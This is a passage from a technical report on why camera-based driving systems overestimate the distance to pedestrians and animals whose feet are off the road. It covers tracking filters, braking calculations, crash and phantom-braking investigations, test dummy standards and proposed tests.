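| Average over all classes | 28.5 | 18.7 |

The low score for general objects weakens the claim that a grid protects against anything unfamiliar, but doesn't refute it, because the score also depends on whether each cell is labelled correctly. If the network marks the correct cells as occupied but labels a rubbish bin as a barrier, its score for general objects falls even though a car could still avoid the bin.

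The pedestrian scores also can't be converted into distance errors in metres. The cells in these tests were 40 centimetres wide, so a child might fill a single column of three cells. If the network places that column one cell too far away, the overlap is zero. At 20 metres, that error is only 2 per cent of the distance, far smaller than the error from a jump. The tests covered only 40 metres in each direction, so accuracy at 60 metres is unknown.

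Tian and colleagues credit part of CTF-Occ's advantage to keeping height information throughout. But for pedestrians on nuScenes, CTF-Occ beat BEVFormer, a bird's-eye-view system that they adapted to output a grid, by less than one point. For pedestrians on Waymo, it scored lower than another adapted system, BEVDet, which reached 10.2.

### Whether a camera-only grid escapes the shortcut

A grid with small enough cells can represent a child 20 metres away with empty space beneath the shoes, but each cell in the *Occ3D* tests is taller than a 35-centimetre jump. *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained* (Stephen, 2022), a machine-translated account of a later Tesla presentation, reports that Tesla's network could also give results for positions within a cell. Even with finer output, the estimated distance can still be wrong.

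The network must still infer which cells to fill from the same kind of images a depth network uses. The ray through the jumping child's shoes passes through the correct cell at 20 metres and reaches the road at 26.7 metres, about 17 cells farther on. In a single image, all these cells correspond to the same pixel. If almost everyone in the training data is standing on the road, filling the cell at road level is nearly always right, and the network can learn that pattern as easily as a depth network can.

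Images from several cameras could correct the error, depending on how far apart the cameras are. If two cameras are ten centimetres apart and have the example focal length, a one-pixel error in matching their images changes the estimated distance of an object 20 metres away by about four metres. Elluswamy didn't give the spacing of Tesla's cameras. Images from several moments also help, because the rate at which the child's image grows as the car approaches depends on the child's true distance. However, the network has to separate that growth from the effect of the child's own movement, and nothing forces it to use this evidence instead of the position of the shoes.

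Tesla's training method could discourage the shortcut. According to Elluswamy, part of the training uses the predicted scene to recreate images that the network didn't receive. If the network has placed a child at 26.7 metres instead of 20, a recreated image from another camera will show the child in the wrong place, and the network is penalised for the error. This helps only if the training data contain enough children who are off the ground. Lidar labels have the same limitation.

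A camera-only grid could therefore avoid the shortcut in principle, but nobody seems to have published a test showing that one does. A convincing test would compare the grid's distance estimates for the same object on the road and above it, rather than check whether the grid can display a gap underneath.

### Mobileye's four distance estimates

Mobileye has been more explicit than most companies about objects that don't touch the road. Its 2020 slide presentation, *Engines Powering L2+ to L4*, puts open car doors in their own category because they are common, critical and have "no ground intersection". It also describes loads sticking out of the back of a vehicle as hovering above the ground plane.

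The slides list the four ways of obtaining distance that VSI Labs described. Isse explains how each works, which makes it possible to determine which of them depend on the road surface:

| Estimate | How it obtains distance | Depends on the road surface? |
|---|---|---|
| Visual road model | Estimates the ground from images and finds where the vehicle is on it | Yes |
| Map | Does the same with the road's shape from Mobileye's map | Yes |
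| Range Net | Uses a neural network trained with measured distances | Not by design, but the network could learn to |
| VIDAR | Triangulates from several cameras | No |

VIDAR, short for "visual lidar", converts its results into a cloud of points and processes them with software designed for lidar. Mobileye intended it partly for the projecting loads. Of the four estimates, it is the only one that a jump clearly wouldn't affect. However, if its software removed the ground first, it could have the same trouble with low objects as lidar does.

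Four estimates provide less protection if several of them assume that the object touches the road. For the jumping child, the road model and the map would both give 26.7 metres. If Range Net had learned to use the contact point, it would give a similar figure, and a simple majority vote would reject VIDAR's correct estimate of 20 metres by three to one. The slides don't explain how Mobileye combines the four estimates, so it isn't known whether this could happen in its system.

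Mobileye applies the same principle to whole systems. Its *AV safety demands true redundancy* describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each able to drive the car. The target in the 2020 slides was ten million hours of driving without a critical sensing error. Two subsystems that each fail about once in 3,200 hours would meet it, because 3,200 squared is about ten million.

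That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. For a raised object, failures of the cameras and the radar-lidar subsystem are much closer to independent than failures of two camera estimates based on the same road surface. Isse cautions that the benefit also depends on how the system combines the two subsystems, which Mobileye had not explained in detail.

Mobileye also uses several methods to detect pedestrians. Its *Pedestrian Safety Month* (2022) lists VIDAR among them, along with a method that separates objects from the road surface. Using several methods makes the system less likely to miss a child, but it doesn't by itself correct an error in the estimated distance.

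### What companies use in 2026

Tesla still relies on cameras. In early 2026, Elluswamy described its Full Self-Driving software as a single end-to-end network that uses no radar, lidar or detailed maps, according to a profile published with the transcript of his talk. The profile is an automated summary of his public appearances, so it is weaker evidence than a technical document. It also does not explain how far the 2022 grid still determines what the car does.

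Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operations with its sixth-generation system, which combines cameras, lidar and radar. When Waymo introduced the system, it had 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres from the car (Waymo, 2024). Auto Connected Car News (2026) reports that the robotaxi Lucid, Nuro and Uber plan to operate also combines these three kinds of sensor.

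Mobileye sells both single-camera and multi-camera systems. In its annual report for 2025, it says its products mainly process images from single cameras, which work alone or with radar and lidar for redundancy. Its basic driver-assistance product uses a forward-facing camera, while SuperVision, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, has 11 cameras. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, SuperVision uses technology from the camera-only subsystem. Surround ADAS, another planned product, can use up to six cameras and five radars.

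Its driverless system has many more sensors. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD, a robotaxi developed with Mobileye, carries 13 cameras, nine lidars and five imaging radars, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*. Mobileye hopes imaging radar will reduce the number of expensive lidars such vehicles need.

### Cameras alone or mixed sensors

Supporters of camera-only systems argue that cameras can provide enough distance information without the cost of additional sensors. Networks can learn to estimate distance from measured examples, and systems can triangulate using several cameras or successive images. Howard and colleagues also note that stereo cameras had finer angular resolution than the lidars and radars of their time, which helps to separate a person from nearby objects. This matters because an accurate range is of little use if the system can't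 tell what produced the echo. Stereo distance errors also shrink quickly as the car approaches an object. With the cameras in the table, a quarter-pixel error changes the distance estimate by 30 centimetres at 20 metres but only eight centimetres at ten metres.

Waymo argues for mixed sensors in a passage reprinted in CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026), saying that safe AI requires "equally resilient inputs" and citing nearly 200 million miles of autonomous driving. The mileage doesn't isolate the effect of lidar or radar on distance measurement, since Waymo's software, maps and operating areas also affect its driving record. The physics is stronger evidence, because lidar and radar measure a jumping child's distance the same way as a standing child's and don't need examples of jumping children to get it right.

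Mobileye's annual report raises a related concern about relying on one large network. It lists the "shortcut-learning problem" among the weaknesses of recent learning-based systems, although it doesn't give contact with the road as an example. Mobileye sells an alternative to such systems, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the experiments by van Dijk and de Croon give independent grounds for it.

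Mixed sensors therefore seem better than cameras alone at measuring the distance to objects off the ground. The size of the advantage in practice depends on how often a camera-only system misjudges this distance and by how much, and Tesla doesn't seem to have published either figure. Adding a radar doesn't guarantee the right result either. Volvo's test cars had one, and averaging a correct radar distance with the camera's would remove only half of the camera's error.

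## Tracking and braking when the distance is in doubt

The braking function normally uses a running estimate of each object's position and speed rather than the distance from a single frame. A program called a tracker makes this estimate by combining the distances from successive frames. When an object hops, how much the resulting distance error affects braking therefore depends on the tracker.

*Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation* (2016) describes a simple design for a robot that moves among people. The program finds each person's position with the ground method and passes it to a Kalman filter, so every reading the filter receives already assumes that the person is touching the ground.

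### Predict, compare, correct

A Kalman filter repeats three steps with every frame. Suppose it currently estimates that a child is 20 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second, and the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later.

1. The filter predicts the new distance from the old distance and speed, which gives 19 metres.
2. It compares this prediction with the camera's new reading. If the reading is 19.4 metres, the gap is 0.4 metres.
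3. It corrects the prediction by a fraction of the gap, called the gain.

In the simplest case, if p is the uncertainty of the prediction and r the uncertainty of the reading, then

gain = p²/(p² + r²)

A one-pixel error at this distance changes the measurement by 0.3 metres, so r is 0.3 metres. With p at 0.2 metres, the gain is 0.31 and the new estimate is 19.1 metres. The filter also attributes part of the gap to an error in the closing speed, so it lowers its estimate of that speed slightly.

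Filtering works well when readings are too large about as often as they are too small. *Pedestrian Tracking with Monocular Camera using Unconstrained 3D Motion Model* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2024) assumes this by modelling measurement noise with a mean of zero. A hop violates the assumption because every reading in the air is too large. The standard filter also calculates its uncertainty from the errors its designers expected, rather than from the errors that occur. If a child on an adult's hip has a steady reading of 46.7 metres instead of 20, the filter settles on 46.7, with the same calculated uncertainty as for a child who really is that far away.

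More elaborate filters don't solve this. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020), a review, describes extended and unscented Kalman filters, which handle curved relationships such as the one between image row and distance. These filters still need a correct model of how image row relates to distance.

### The hop in two filters

The table shows how two simplified filters track the earlier 35-centimetre hop. The child takes off 20 metres away, the car closes at 10 metres per second, and both filters start with the correct distance and speed. At each frame, a filter corrects its distance estimate by a fraction, called the gain, of the gap between the measured and predicted distances. It also corrects its speed estimate by a percentage of that gap divided by the frame time. The responsive filter uses a gain of 0.9 and a speed correction of 94 per cent, and the smoothing filter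 uses 0.3 and 5 per cent. Range rates are in metres per second, and the true rate is always −10.

| Time | True distance | Reading | Responsive filter: distance | Range rate | Smoothing filter: distance | Range rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 19 m | 22.4 m | 22.1 m | +22 | 20.0 m | −8 |
| 0.2 s | 18 m | 23.5 m | 23.6 m | +15 | 20.5 m | −6 |
| 0.3 s | 17 m | 22.6 m | 22.8 m | −9 | 20.7 m | −5 |
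| 0.4 s | 16 m | 19.7 m | 19.9 m | −30 | 20.0 m | −5 |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 16.0 m | 16.1 m | −39 | 18.5 m | −7 |
| 0.6 s | 14 m | 14.0 m | 13.8 m | −22 | 16.6 m | −9 |
| 0.7 s | 13 m | 13.0 m | 12.9 m | −9 | 14.9 m | −10 |

The responsive filter passes on nearly all of the hop's false speeds. The smoothing filter avoids them, but it still places the child almost two metres too far away at 0.7 seconds, after the child has landed and the readings are correct again. Smoothing over many bounces doesn't remove the error. The error averages 21 per cent during the hop's time in the air, so if a pogo rider spends 0.53 seconds of each 0.75-second bounce in the air, the average distance reading settles at about 15 per cent too far.

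A third approach is to ignore any reading that differs too much from the prediction, say by more than 1.5 metres. This works very well for the hop in the table. The filter ignores the first four readings, continues on its correct prediction, and accepts the fifth reading, which is within a metre of that prediction.

The same rule fails if tracking begins while the child is in mid-air, for example because the child has just come into view from behind a van. Suppose the filter's first two readings are those at 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. From these it calculates a distance of 22.6 metres and a closing speed of 9.5 metres per second, so it predicts 21.6 metres next and rejects the reading of 19.7. At 0.6 seconds it predicts 19.7 metres and rejects the correct reading of 14.

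Trackers don't usually reject readings forever. The robot's tracker starts a new filter for a reading that stays unmatched for several frames. In this example, that would put a second child on the map at the right distance, with the first still several metres behind.

### How late braking becomes a collision

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, its brakes take effect half a second after the braking command, and it then slows by 8 metres per second every second. It covers 5 metres during the delay and 10²/(2 × 8), or 6.25 metres, while braking, so it needs 11.25 metres to stop.

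If the estimated distance is always a third too large, the estimate reaches 11.25 metres when the child is really 8.4 metres away. After the delay, 3.4 metres remain. The car hits the child at √(100 − 2 × 8 × 3.44), or about 6.7 metres per second (24 kilometres per hour).

A more general way to write this is

impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × shortfall)

where the shortfall is the distance by which the order came too late. The formula holds as long as the brakes take effect before the impact. Because of the square root, even small overestimates matter.

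| Overestimate | True distance when braking is ordered | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25 m | Car stops in time |
| 10% | 10.2 m | 4.0 m/s |
| 15%, as for the smoothed pogo rider | 9.8 m | 4.8 m/s |
| 33% | 8.4 m | 6.7 m/s |
| 50% | 7.5 m | 7.7 m/s |
| 125% | 5.0 m | 10 m/s |

A single hop at the wrong moment can be almost as dangerous as a constant error. If the child takes off when the car is 12 metres away, the readings stay above 11.25 metres until the child is actually about 8.6 metres away, and the car hits the child at about 6.5 metres per second. The smoothing filter can cause a collision even if the hop comes earlier. In the table's example, its estimate reaches 11.25 metres about 0.7 metres too late, 0.4 seconds after the child has landed, and the car hits the child at about 3.3 metres per second.

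These figures assume the system takes the closing speed from the car's speedometer. If it calculates the speed from the same distance estimates, a constant one-third overestimate makes the closing speed 13.3 metres per second. The system then calculates that it needs 17.8 metres to stop, and brakes when the child is really 13.3 metres away, earlier than necessary. A constant error can therefore cause late or early braking, depending on where the speed comes from. During a hop, the calculated speed does not compensate for the distance error in this way, because the child first appears to recede.

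A braking trigger based on the object's growth in the image would avoid both errors, although a jumping body still changes shape. NVIDIA's *Object tracking and time-to-collision estimation for autonomous systems and applications* (2023), a patent application, describes calculating the time to collision from this growth.

### Tracking height as well as distance

The most direct remedy is to stop assuming that the object is on the road. Krejčí and colleagues did this for pedestrians by letting the tracked position move in all three dimensions. Their filter instead estimates distance from body height, which it assumes to average 1.65 metres with a standard deviation of ten centimetres. The filter can correct its estimate of a pedestrian's height as frames arrive, but it keeps pulling that estimate back towards the average.

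For an adult, this should largely remove the error from a jump. If a 1.2-metre child were standing 20 metres away, it would at first place the child at 27.5 metres. At that distance, the ray through the child's shoes is 52 centimetres below the surface of a flat road. A tracker that also had a model of the road could use the tracked height to reject that position and conclude that the person was short.

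The tests give little evidence about accuracy. The videos had no measured 3D positions, so Krejčí and colleagues calculated the reference distances from their own guesses of each person's height. Their filter uses the same relationship between height and distance, so the comparison mostly checks consistency. The examples show people walking, and the model leaves out camera motion. The filter was also about ten times slower than the two simpler filters tested.

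Letting the height of the feet vary makes distance less certain for people on the ground too, because contact with the road is normally good evidence of distance. Allowing the feet to be 20 centimetres off the road adds about three metres of uncertainty at 20 metres, compared with 0.3 metres from a one-pixel error. One proposal is to run two filters, one for a person on the road and one for a person in the air whose height must follow gravity, and to switch to the second when it fits better. No published driving system seems to do this for jumping pedestrians.

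NVIDIA's *Joint 2d and 3d object tracking for autonomous systems and applications* (2023) offers a partial solution by tracking an object's position in the image and in space together. If the object suddenly moved up in the image with no matching change in size, the tracker could treat the movement as a change in height instead of distance. This use is also a proposal, as the application's abstract doesn't mention raised objects.

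### Wider uncertainty and limits on speed

When the distance cues disagree, a tracker could assign more uncertainty to the ground reading. Raising r from 0.3 metres to three lowers the gain in the earlier example from 0.31 to below 0.01, so the filter relies almost entirely on its prediction. It also responds more slowly to real changes. If the child starts running towards the car at three metres per second during that half-second, the estimated distance ends up about 1.5 metres too large.

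Wider uncertainty is most useful when another sensor can take over. NVIDIA's developer post *DRIVE Labs* describes a system that matches camera and radar objects by position, velocity, time to collision and other measures, then combines them according to their uncertainty. Suppose the radar puts the jumping child at 20 metres, with an uncertainty of 15 centimetres, and the camera puts the child at 26.7 metres. With the camera's usual uncertainty of 0.3 metres, the weighted average is 21.3 metres. If the camera's uncertainty is widened to 3 metres, the average is within 2 centimetres of the radar's distance. The system must first match the two detections, which is harder when the camera shows the child receding and the radar shows the child approaching.

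A filter tracking a kangaroo should increase the uncertainty of the reading, not the uncertainty of motion. NVIDIA's *Object tracking using classifications for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems and applications* (2026), another patent application, gives each class of object its own uncertainty of motion, for example from a lookup table. A large value for kangaroos would make the prediction less certain, which raises p and the gain, so the filter would follow the false readings more closely.

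A limit on the pedestrian's speed is simpler. Krejčí and colleagues assume that pedestrians move at no more than three metres per second, but use this figure only to set the initial uncertainty. A tracker could also enforce it as a limit. With the car at ten metres per second, the range rate would have to stay between −13 and −7 metres per second. In the table's hop, the estimate would be at most 1.2 metres too large, compared with 5.6 metres for the unfiltered reading. However, three metres per second is slow for a running child, and raising the limit to six would double the largest error to 2.4 metres.

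The limit has the same weakness as rejecting outliers. If tracking starts at the top of the hop, the estimate is still 4.7 metres too large just after landing. The limit lets that error shrink by only three metres per second, so the car would reach the child before the estimate was corrected.

### Acting on the nearest plausible distance

The remedy for this weakness is for the tracker to accept a sudden nearer reading at once but resist a sudden farther one. This is reasonable because nothing visible on a flat road is below the surface, so the ground formula gives the largest distance at which the object could be. In the mid-air case, the tracker then corrects its estimate as soon as the child lands. But a pitch error or a badly drawn box can produce a reading that is too near, and the tracker would accept that too.

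The system could also calculate a smallest plausible distance and brake on that. If it allows for jumps of up to 35 centimetres, the example camera gives

nearest distance = Z'(1.4 − 0.35)/1.4 = 0.75Z'

For the child in the air, this distance is 20 metres, which is correct. For someone standing at 20 metres, it is 15 metres, so the car would start braking when a standing person was 15 metres away instead of 11.25. At ten metres per second, that is less than 0.4 seconds early. A person walking across the road moves about half a metre in that time, so the car will brake for some people who would just have cleared the lane.

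The system would brake absurdly early if it had to allow for every raised object. A load can hang 1.2 metres above the road, and with that allowance the car would have to begin emergency braking 79 metres from every pedestrian. The rule therefore depends on the system recognising what an object is and how high it could be.

The NVIDIA patent already calculates a minimum distance, but it is used only to replace network estimates that fall below it. Yang and colleagues advise making the band between the minimum and maximum narrow close to the car and wider farther away. Braking based on the minimum distance is a proposal, and it would need a minimum calculated without assuming that the object touches the road.

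### The price of caution

Developers have good reasons to limit unnecessary braking, but the limits can be dangerous. In 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The system discarded her tracking history with each change, so it never predicted her path correctly.

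The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had designed the system to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. The system also limited automated braking to seven metres per second squared, although the car could manage about nine on that road. The braking could increase by only five metres per second squared each second, so reaching the limit would have taken 1.4 seconds. If braking within these limits couldn't prevent a collision, the system didn't brake hard to make the collision less severe.

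Uber afterwards changed the software to keep the tracking history when the classification changes and to brake up to its limit even if it can't avoid the collision. Keeping the history also matters for a pogo rider, whom a detector might classify as a pedestrian in one frame and something else in the next. If the tracker restarted each time the classification changed, it could repeatedly start while the rider was in mid-air, when rejecting outliers and limiting speed work worst.

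Unnecessary braking also causes crashes. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating Honda's Insight and Passport models over emergency braking for obstacles that weren't there. NHTSA had 475 reports among 295,125 vehicles, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025). Three of the reports mentioned a crash and two alleged injuries. Honda suggested that some customers hadn't understood the system's limitations.

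The consequences can be worse with lorries. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that an investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks found 24 reports involving a crash, 13 alleging an injury and one involving a death. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article on the delay of a US braking rule, says some false activations brought the truck to a complete stop in its lane. Radar doesn't prevent such mistakes. Paccar recalled its trucks because a software fault made the radar treat objects in the left lane as relevant to the truck.

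Tesla's "phantom braking" was milder. Drivers reported that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour on highways with nothing in front of them, but no car came to a complete stop. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) attributes these slowdowns to functions such as cruise control, not to emergency braking. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation of nearly 695,000 cars after software updates. The agency judged the demonstrated risk to be low, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

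This contrast suggests that mild false slowing is less dangerous than hard false braking, but it can't show how much less, because complaints depend on who chooses to report and a car differs greatly from a loaded lorry. Complaints about Tesla rose when the company stopped using radar, but they also rose after publicity about a recall, so the first rise may not be evidence against cameras.

Regulators also lack good figures. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its emergency-braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031 for large carmakers. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called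 the delay unnecessary and said it endangered road users.

### Slowing early

A car can brake partially when the distance is in doubt. In the braking example, the one-third overestimate delays the order to brake fully until the child is 8.4 metres away. The car can still stop from there if it is travelling at 8.3 metres per second instead of ten. It only needs to slow by two metres per second every second to reach that speed in time, starting when the child is 16.3 metres away and the estimate is 21.7.

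If this is a false alarm and the car speeds up again at the same rate, it loses about 0.15 seconds. If the driver behind takes one second to react, the gap shrinks by about one metre. If the car had braked at eight metres per second squared, the gap would have shrunk by four metres, and the driver would be approaching the car at eight metres per second instead of 1.7.

However, the car must keep the original 11.25-metre trigger for hard braking. If it recalculates its stopping distance for the lower speed but still uses the inflated estimate, it brakes late again and hits the child at 5.8 metres per second. Slowing early is also this report's own proposal, as none of the patents or developer documents above describes it as a response to doubt about whether an object is touching the road.

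## Finding and testing rare raised objects before they are met on the road

Driving data contains very few objects in the air, so developers have to find, stage or generate more examples to test whether a remedy works. Companies have described how they look for rare events in general but have published almost nothing about people or animals off the ground.

### Searching fleet recordings

A fleet of test cars records far more data than people can review. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that less than 1 per cent of the data its cars collect is helpful, Tech Brew reported. Motional therefore built Omnitag, which uses machine learning to search video, audio and lidar recordings. Tech Brew's article doesn't mention jumping people or animals among the things Omnitag finds.

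To find hops in recordings from cars with lidar, a developer could list every pedestrian whom the camera places at least 20 per cent farther away than the lidar does. With the example camera, this would catch any jump higher than about 23 centimetres if the camera's estimate relied only on the contact point. It would also catch a child carried on an adult's hip, for whom the distance error stays constant.

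A camera-only fleet could search for impossible speeds instead. In the first tenth of a second of the earlier 35-centimetre hop, the child's estimated position moves along the road at 34 metres per second, about three times as fast as the best sprinters run. Software can also use later frames of the recording to measure the error without a second sensor, provided the child jumps roughly on the spot. When the child lands, the estimate is correct again at 14.7 metres. The car has driven 3.3 metres since the frame in which the estimate was 23.5 metres, so the child was really about 18 metres away in that frame.

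Both searches will also return clips in which the car pitched, the box was badly drawn or the person's feet were hidden. Suppose a fleet has recorded ten million pedestrians, 100 of whom hop. A search that finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others also returns about 10,000 false results, so reviewers have to watch about 112 clips for each real hop. If a second check removes 95 per cent of the false results, for example by discarding clips in which everything in the image moved up together, that number falls to about seven.

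### Staging and generating scenes

On a closed track, a person can safely jump in front of a parked car while its software records distances. This setup can measure the distance error, but a braking test needs a moving car and a dummy. Tests with animals are harder to stage, and Volvo filmed kangaroos in a nature reserve. In 2025 and 2026, no company seems to have published a staged test with a jumping person or animal.

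Simulation lets engineers test raised objects without endangering anyone. In a conventional simulator, an engineer places a three-dimensional model of a child at a known position and raises it by 35 centimetres. The program then calculates what each camera and lidar would record, including the shadow, which is now separated from the child's feet. The engineer knows the exact distance, but a network may react differently to artificial images than to real ones.

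Newer simulators generate scenes with a neural network. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it by writing a text prompt, placing road users in a layout, or choosing how the car drives. It can turn a phone or dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. The published examples include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a car-sized tumbleweed. None of the captions mentions a jumping person or animal, although a text prompt or a home video of someone on a pogo stick might produce one.

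Generated lidar data needs checking before anyone uses it to measure this error. Waymo says it transfers knowledge from ordinary video, which contains no measured distances, into lidar output. If the generator has learned that people stand on the road, it could draw a child in the air 20 metres away but place the lidar points at 26.7 metres. A camera network that made the same error would then appear to be correct. A conventional simulator doesn't have this problem, because the engineer sets the child's position.

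### What official tests do with the dummy's feet

The best-known pedestrian-braking tests come from Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) uses an adult dummy that walks across the road at 5 kilometres per hour or runs across at 8, and a child dummy that comes out from behind parked vehicles. In other tests, the adult dummy walks along the lane ahead of the car or crosses while the car is turning. A low platform under the dummy moves it. AI Online, relying on the manufacturer's account, lists belt-driven and self-propelled platforms among the approved equipment.

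The dummies follow ISO 19206-2 (ISO, 2018), which specifies an average-sized man walking and a child of six or seven running. The shoes "should not be more than 25 mm above the road surface", and a dummy with moving legs must not appear to levitate. At 25 mm, the example camera would overestimate the distance by less than 2 per cent. Real runners have both feet off the ground for part of every stride, but a child dummy with fixed legs is posed as if its front foot has just landed.

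These rules keep the dummy realistic, since a system might fail to recognise a floating one for reasons that don't apply to real pedestrians. But they also ensure that the ground-contact assumption holds almost exactly in every test. Euro NCAP also limits the track's slope to 1 per cent along its length, so the flat-ground assumption holds almost exactly too. In principle, a car that judged distance entirely from the contact point could earn full marks.

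Euro NCAP varies the tests through "robustness layers", which change the dummy's speed, starting position or heading, and add clutter, darkness or glare. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), which gives laboratories instructions for running some of these variations, has no section on foot height. Another layer covers pedestrians with a different appearance, such as an unusual shape or accessories, which might include a pogo stick. For that layer, the manufacturer supplies evidence from real driving. This evidence may show only that the car detects and classifies the object, and a car could do that for every pogo rider while still overestimating their distance.

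The test in which a child comes out from behind parked vehicles is a partial exception. If the child's head appears above a bonnet first, the lowest visible point is above the road, as it is for any pedestrian whose feet are hidden. But the whole child comes into view before the impact, so the test doesn't show what happens when the distance error lasts until the car has to brake.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152*, the international rule on emergency braking for cars and vans, uses a soft dummy, termed a pedestrian target. According to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152*, the UN working party received ISO 19206-2 in January 2019, while it was drafting the regulation, so the 25-millimetre limit probably applies there too. None of the published proposals for changing the regulation suggests a test with raised feet. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS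 Regulations* (2025) records that Germany suggested work on pedestrians at night, blind spots and pedal errors in September 2025.

Australia, where kangaroos make the problem most pressing, is basing its own rule on the same text. The Australian Government's consultation draft, *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, would apply the requirements for cars, pedestrians and bicycles to all the vehicles it covers, but it has no scenario for kangaroos.

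### A test that would reveal the error

A useful test would start with a 1.2-metre child dummy standing on a flat road 20 metres from the car, then change one condition at a time. The table gives the distances three methods would produce with the example camera. The second method assumes the system knows the exact shape of the road, and the third assumes everyone is 1.7 metres tall.

| Condition | True distance | Contact point, flat road | Contact point, known road | Body height |
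|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m | 28.3 m |
| Feet 35 cm up | 20 m | 26.7 m | 26.7 m | 28.3 m |
| Feet 35 cm up, twice as far away | 40 m | 53.3 m | 53.3 m | 56.7 m |
| Feet 35 cm up, 1.7 m adult | 20 m | 26.7 m | 26.7 m | 20 m |
| Feet on a road that climbs at 3.5% after 10 m | 20 m | 26.7 m | 20 m | 28.3 m |
| Feet 35 cm above that road | 20 m | 40 m | 25 m | 28.3 m |

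Each method of judging distance produces a different pattern of results, which could show what a system relies on. The most important test is to raise the feet in steps, say to 10, 20, 35 and 50 centimetres. The system is following the contact point if its estimates rise to 21.5, 23.3, 26.7 and 31.1 metres, and is not if they stay at 20. An estimate of 22 metres at 35 centimetres is 30 per cent of the way from 20 metres to the contact-point distance, which suggests that the system combines several cues.

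The two rows with a climbing road separate the assumptions that developers often confuse. If a system gives the right distance when the dummy's feet are on the slope, but 25 metres when they are raised off it, the system can handle a road that isn't flat and still wrongly assumes that the object touches it.

The effect of shadow needs a separate test, with the feet raised each time. The tester could use diffuse light, then high sun, then diffuse light with a dark mat on the road below the shoes. If the estimate drops from 26.7 metres to about 20 when the mat is added, the system may be mistaking the dark patch for the child's lower edge. In that case, it would be right in sunshine only because of the shadow, and would be wrong again on a cloudy day.

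For each run, the tester should record the signed distance error and the moment of braking. Under Euro NCAP's existing definition of that moment, the laboratory finds the first point where the car's deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², then works back to where it first passed 1 m/s². In the braking example from the previous section, a steady overestimate of one third delays braking by 0.28 seconds. Euro NCAP's instruments take at least 100 readings a second, so that delay would be easy to measure.

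A dummy held at a fixed height tests the distance calculation but not how the tracker handles the false speeds during a hop. To test that, the equipment would have to lift the dummy 35 centimetres and return it to the road in about half a second.

It is hard to hold the dummy up without spoiling the test. A post beneath it touches the road and gives the camera a new contact point where the child would be standing. ISO's definition of a carrier includes cables and beams, so the dummy could hang from above. But Euro NCAP doesn't permit test areas where the car has to pass under a gantry, which might affect its sensors. A cable with no other structure over the lane might avoid both problems.

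Euro NCAP could assess how cars respond to raised pedestrians the way it already assesses head-on collisions between cars. It doesn't routinely run those collisions on the track because its platforms are limited and the tests risk damage. Instead, it lets manufacturers submit simulations or their own track data, and keeps the right to check the claims physically.

### Why pasting a person higher in an image is not enough

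A much easier test is to cut a child out of a photograph and paste the child 17.5 rows higher, which corresponds to a 35-centimetre jump at 20 metres. This edit isolates one cue well, as in van Dijk and de Croon's experiments, but it leaves out most of the evidence that a real jump provides.

A child pasted into an image keeps a standing posture and usually has no separate shadow on the road. A network may get the distance wrong because the shadow is missing, or get it right because it reacted to the edges of the cutout.

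Video makes the edit harder. A shift of 17.5 rows corresponds to 35 centimetres at 20 metres but only 17.5 centimetres at 10 metres, so a child raised by the same number of rows in every frame would seem to sink as the car approached. The editor would have to recalculate the shift for each frame to account for gravity and the car's movement. The edit also has to match in every camera, and lidar and radar recordings would still show the child on the ground. A system that combines sensors would then receive conflicting data, which a real jump doesn't cause.

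A pasted image can't show when the car would brake, because the car isn't driving. Such edits are most useful for screening. If a network estimates a greater distance when the child is pasted higher in the image, the developers have a good reason to pay for a real test.

### Recording the weakness under ISO 21448

Carmakers also need a way to record such a weakness once they know about it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The camera, computer and brakes may all work as designed, but the design can't handle the situation. The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. An entry for raised objects might look like this:

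| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Automatic braking for pedestrians |
| Functional insufficiency | The distance calculation places an object's lowest visible point on the road |
| Triggering condition | An object in the car's path has its lowest visible point above the road |
| Hazardous behaviour | Braking starts too late |
| Possible harm | The car hits a child at 24 km/h, as in the previous section's example |
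| Possible measures | A second distance measurement, a check on calculated height, slowing early |
| Evidence | Distance error and moment of braking at each foot height |

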